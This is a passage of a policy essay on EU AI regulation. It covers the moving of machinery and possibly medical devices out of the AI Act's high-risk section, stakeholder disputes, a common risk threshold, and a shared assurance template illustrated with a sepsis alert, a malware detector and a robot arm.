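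The European Union said it moved machinery because the two laws might overlap and because machinery has its own specific character. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording. It is stronger than the wording for aviation, which only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules.

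Trade unions object to the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the European Trade Union Confederation's view in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise somebody stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani warn that the new rules may turn out weaker than the old ones, and that makers face uncertainty until August 2028. Makers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but they point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

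The move explains less of the limbo than the unions suggest, because the postponed duties would not have applied until 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Machinery law also has some rules on self-evolving behaviour and malicious interference, though they are much less detailed than the AI Act's. The main drawback of the move is that the AI Act's duties would have taken effect automatically in August 2028, whereas the new machinery rules depend on the Commission writing them well and on time. The unions have reason to worry about that, since two deadlines for standards have already been missed.

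Medical devices stay under both laws, but the amendment includes measures to reduce duplication. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify duties that it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of requirements. Bodies that certify medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, which could delay assessments if certifiers have not obtained a separate designation by then.

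Under another provision, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the maker's duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The maker of a sepsis alert therefore has a reason to launch before August 2028 and then put off significant design changes, including ones that would fix a known failure.

### The dispute over medical devices

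Medical devices may follow machinery from Section A to Section B. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simpler device rules after an evaluation found that the existing ones caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). An article in the proposal would move both device laws to Section B.

The machinery amendment requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements by a fixed date. The medical device proposal is weaker on this point because it would allow the Commission to bring back some requirements later but not oblige it to, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, written while both reforms were still proposals. Duties that protect patients from biased models, or from models that deteriorate unnoticed, might never return.

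MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wants a single assessment. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (April 2026) supported keeping the substance of the AI requirements. After negotiators left devices under both laws, its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) called for the requirements to operate through device law, without a second conformity assessment. It also argued that device law is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds complexity without raising standards. The claim about standards is doubtful, because the EU's own device and AI coordinating bodies accept, in guidance cited by the Petrie-Flom Center, that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

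Doctors and consumer groups want devices to stay in Section A. A joint statement published by CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, calls the proposal "an unacceptable rollback". Its signatories include organisations for hospitals, pharmacists and standardisation. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) adds that inconsistent rules between sectors could reduce trust in medical AI and so slow its adoption. The German Medical Association (2026) would also prefer to keep devices in Section A, but suggests, as an alternative, writing the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and its duties for organisations that use such systems, into device law.

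That alternative is close to what MedTech Europe says it wants. It could let doctors keep the protections while manufacturers go through only one assessment. The remaining disagreement is whether the requirements would be complete and binding from the first day. The Commission's text does not ensure that they would be.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members save money without them, so neither group is neutral on how much testing patients need. Parliament and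 the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

The different treatment of machines and medical devices is weak evidence about which approach is safer. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, and Ståhl and Romani attribute it to lobbying by the machinery industry. The two sources disagree about nearly everything else, but neither describes a finding that AI in machinery is less dangerous than AI in medical devices.

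### A common threshold of acceptable risk

The best argument for a common threshold is that a death matters equally whatever causes it. If one regulator accepts a risk that another forbids, society may spend money on small risks while it neglects larger ones. Britain's workplace safety regulator has long used general limits. It considers a yearly risk of death intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

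A common error rate would not work. Suppose that the law allowed every AI system to err 1% of the time.

- To miss only 1% of cases, a sepsis alert would have to flag so many patients that staff would ignore it.
- A malware detector that scans 100,000 harmless files a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them.
- A camera model on a robot that people approach 1,000 times a day would miss somebody ten times a day.

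Supporters can reply that the limit should apply to harm instead of errors. This is better, but the starting points differ. Suppose that 5% of patients develop sepsis, that the alert misses 40% of them, and that one in 100 of those missed patients dies because staff trusted the alert's silence. This comes to

0.05 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 200 deaths per million patients. If earlier treatment saves another 500 patients per million, the hospital should keep the alert while it works on the misses. A robot arm that caused 200 deaths per million approaches would kill somebody every five days at 1,000 approaches a day.

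Patients with sepsis are in danger whether or not the hospital has an alert, so the fair comparison is between care with the alert and care without it. The robot arm introduces a new danger. A robotaxi falls between these cases because it replaces a human driver, who also has accidents. Malware mostly causes lost data, lost money and disruption, and how often it does so depends on how many attackers are interested. A limit on deaths would therefore leave out most of the harm a malware detector is meant to prevent.

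General limits can still be useful for similar risks. A worker beside a robot arm and a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi both face a danger imposed by a machine, and regulators could reasonably compare the two. The British limits are also far apart, which leaves most of the decision to people who know the particular workplace.

### One template for three systems

A common template makes it easier to see what different fields can share. The entries for the three systems below are illustrative.

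| Entry | Sepsis alert | Malware detector | Robot arm | What fields can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that matter | Missed patient; too many false alerts | Missed ransomware; vital program blocked | Missed person; needless stops | The duty to name errors in both directions |
| Limit | At least 60% of cases caught, and treatment no later than before | At most one false alarm in 100,000 harmless files | Collision in at most one of 100 million approaches | The way to calculate a confidence limit |
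| Opponent | Unlikely unless it reads outside text | Adapts within days | Possible, but needs access | The form of the threat model |
| Fallback | Show "no score"; nurses check the patient | Block or isolate the file | Stop, unless somebody is trapped | The duty to test the fallback |
| Outcome data | Days to months later, and altered by treatment | Weeks later, from new scans | Near misses often, injuries rarely | A record of where the labels came from |
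| Evidence expires | When the laboratory, threshold or software changes | At the next weekly update | When the camera, load or layout changes | The rule that every claim has an end date or a trigger |

The last column contains questions, forms and calculations. Nearly everything in the other columns depends on the sector, and some of it on the individual site. For example, hospitals need different alert settings for the same Epic sepsis model, so even a single national threshold would be too broad.

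A shared template is still worthwhile because blank entries are easy to notice. A robot maker who has to fill in "opponent" may realise that anybody can stick an adversarial patch on the workbench. A security company that has to fill in "fallback" may realise that its product could block a hospital's laboratory software. A completed entry can still be wrong. The template has a space for the source of the labels, but only somebody who knows how clinicians diagnose sepsis can judge whether those labels are good.

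A supplier that sells one model to customers in all three fields could fill in some entries once, including the version, the training data and the known weaknesses. Test results may not apply to every customer's system. For example, a hospital that lets the model send messages cannot rely on prompt-injection tests of a chatbot, and has to repeat them with its own tools connected.

### A layered arrangement

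These arguments point towards a layered framework. Every field would use the same vocabulary, process and form of evidence. A general law would set minimum duties. Each sector would apply them through its own assessment and set the thresholds, which hospitals or factories would adjust where local conditions differ.

EU law already has parts of a shared framework. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, EU law also treats it as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, as far as the maker's declaration covers them, so the same evidence can satisfy both laws. The new arrangement for machinery also combines two laws, with the AI Act supplying the requirements and machinery law the procedure.

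Its weak point is the transfer from one law to the other, when requirements can arrive late or incomplete. Legislators could deal with this by making the general duties apply automatically until the sector's own rules are ready. Ståhl and Romani's objection would then be much weaker, and the Commission would have a reason to finish on time. Makers might object to having to prepare for two sets of rules, but they would have less to change if the sector's rules kept the same requirements.

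There is moderate evidence that very different fields can share an assurance process. Engineers have applied the York method, AMLAS, to pedestrian detection and to prostate cancer, though specialists still had to decide what counted as safe in each case. There is no evidence yet that shared legal duties reduce harm, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun to apply.

If medical devices stay in Section A, then from August 2028 researchers could compare machines regulated under one law with medical devices regulated under two. The comparison would be rough because the products differ in many other ways. Comparing versions of a product sold in both markets would be more informative. For example, a company that sold nearly the same lifting robot to hospitals as a medical device and to warehouses as a machine would go through both procedures. It could report which faults each procedure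 exposed, how long each took and what each cost.
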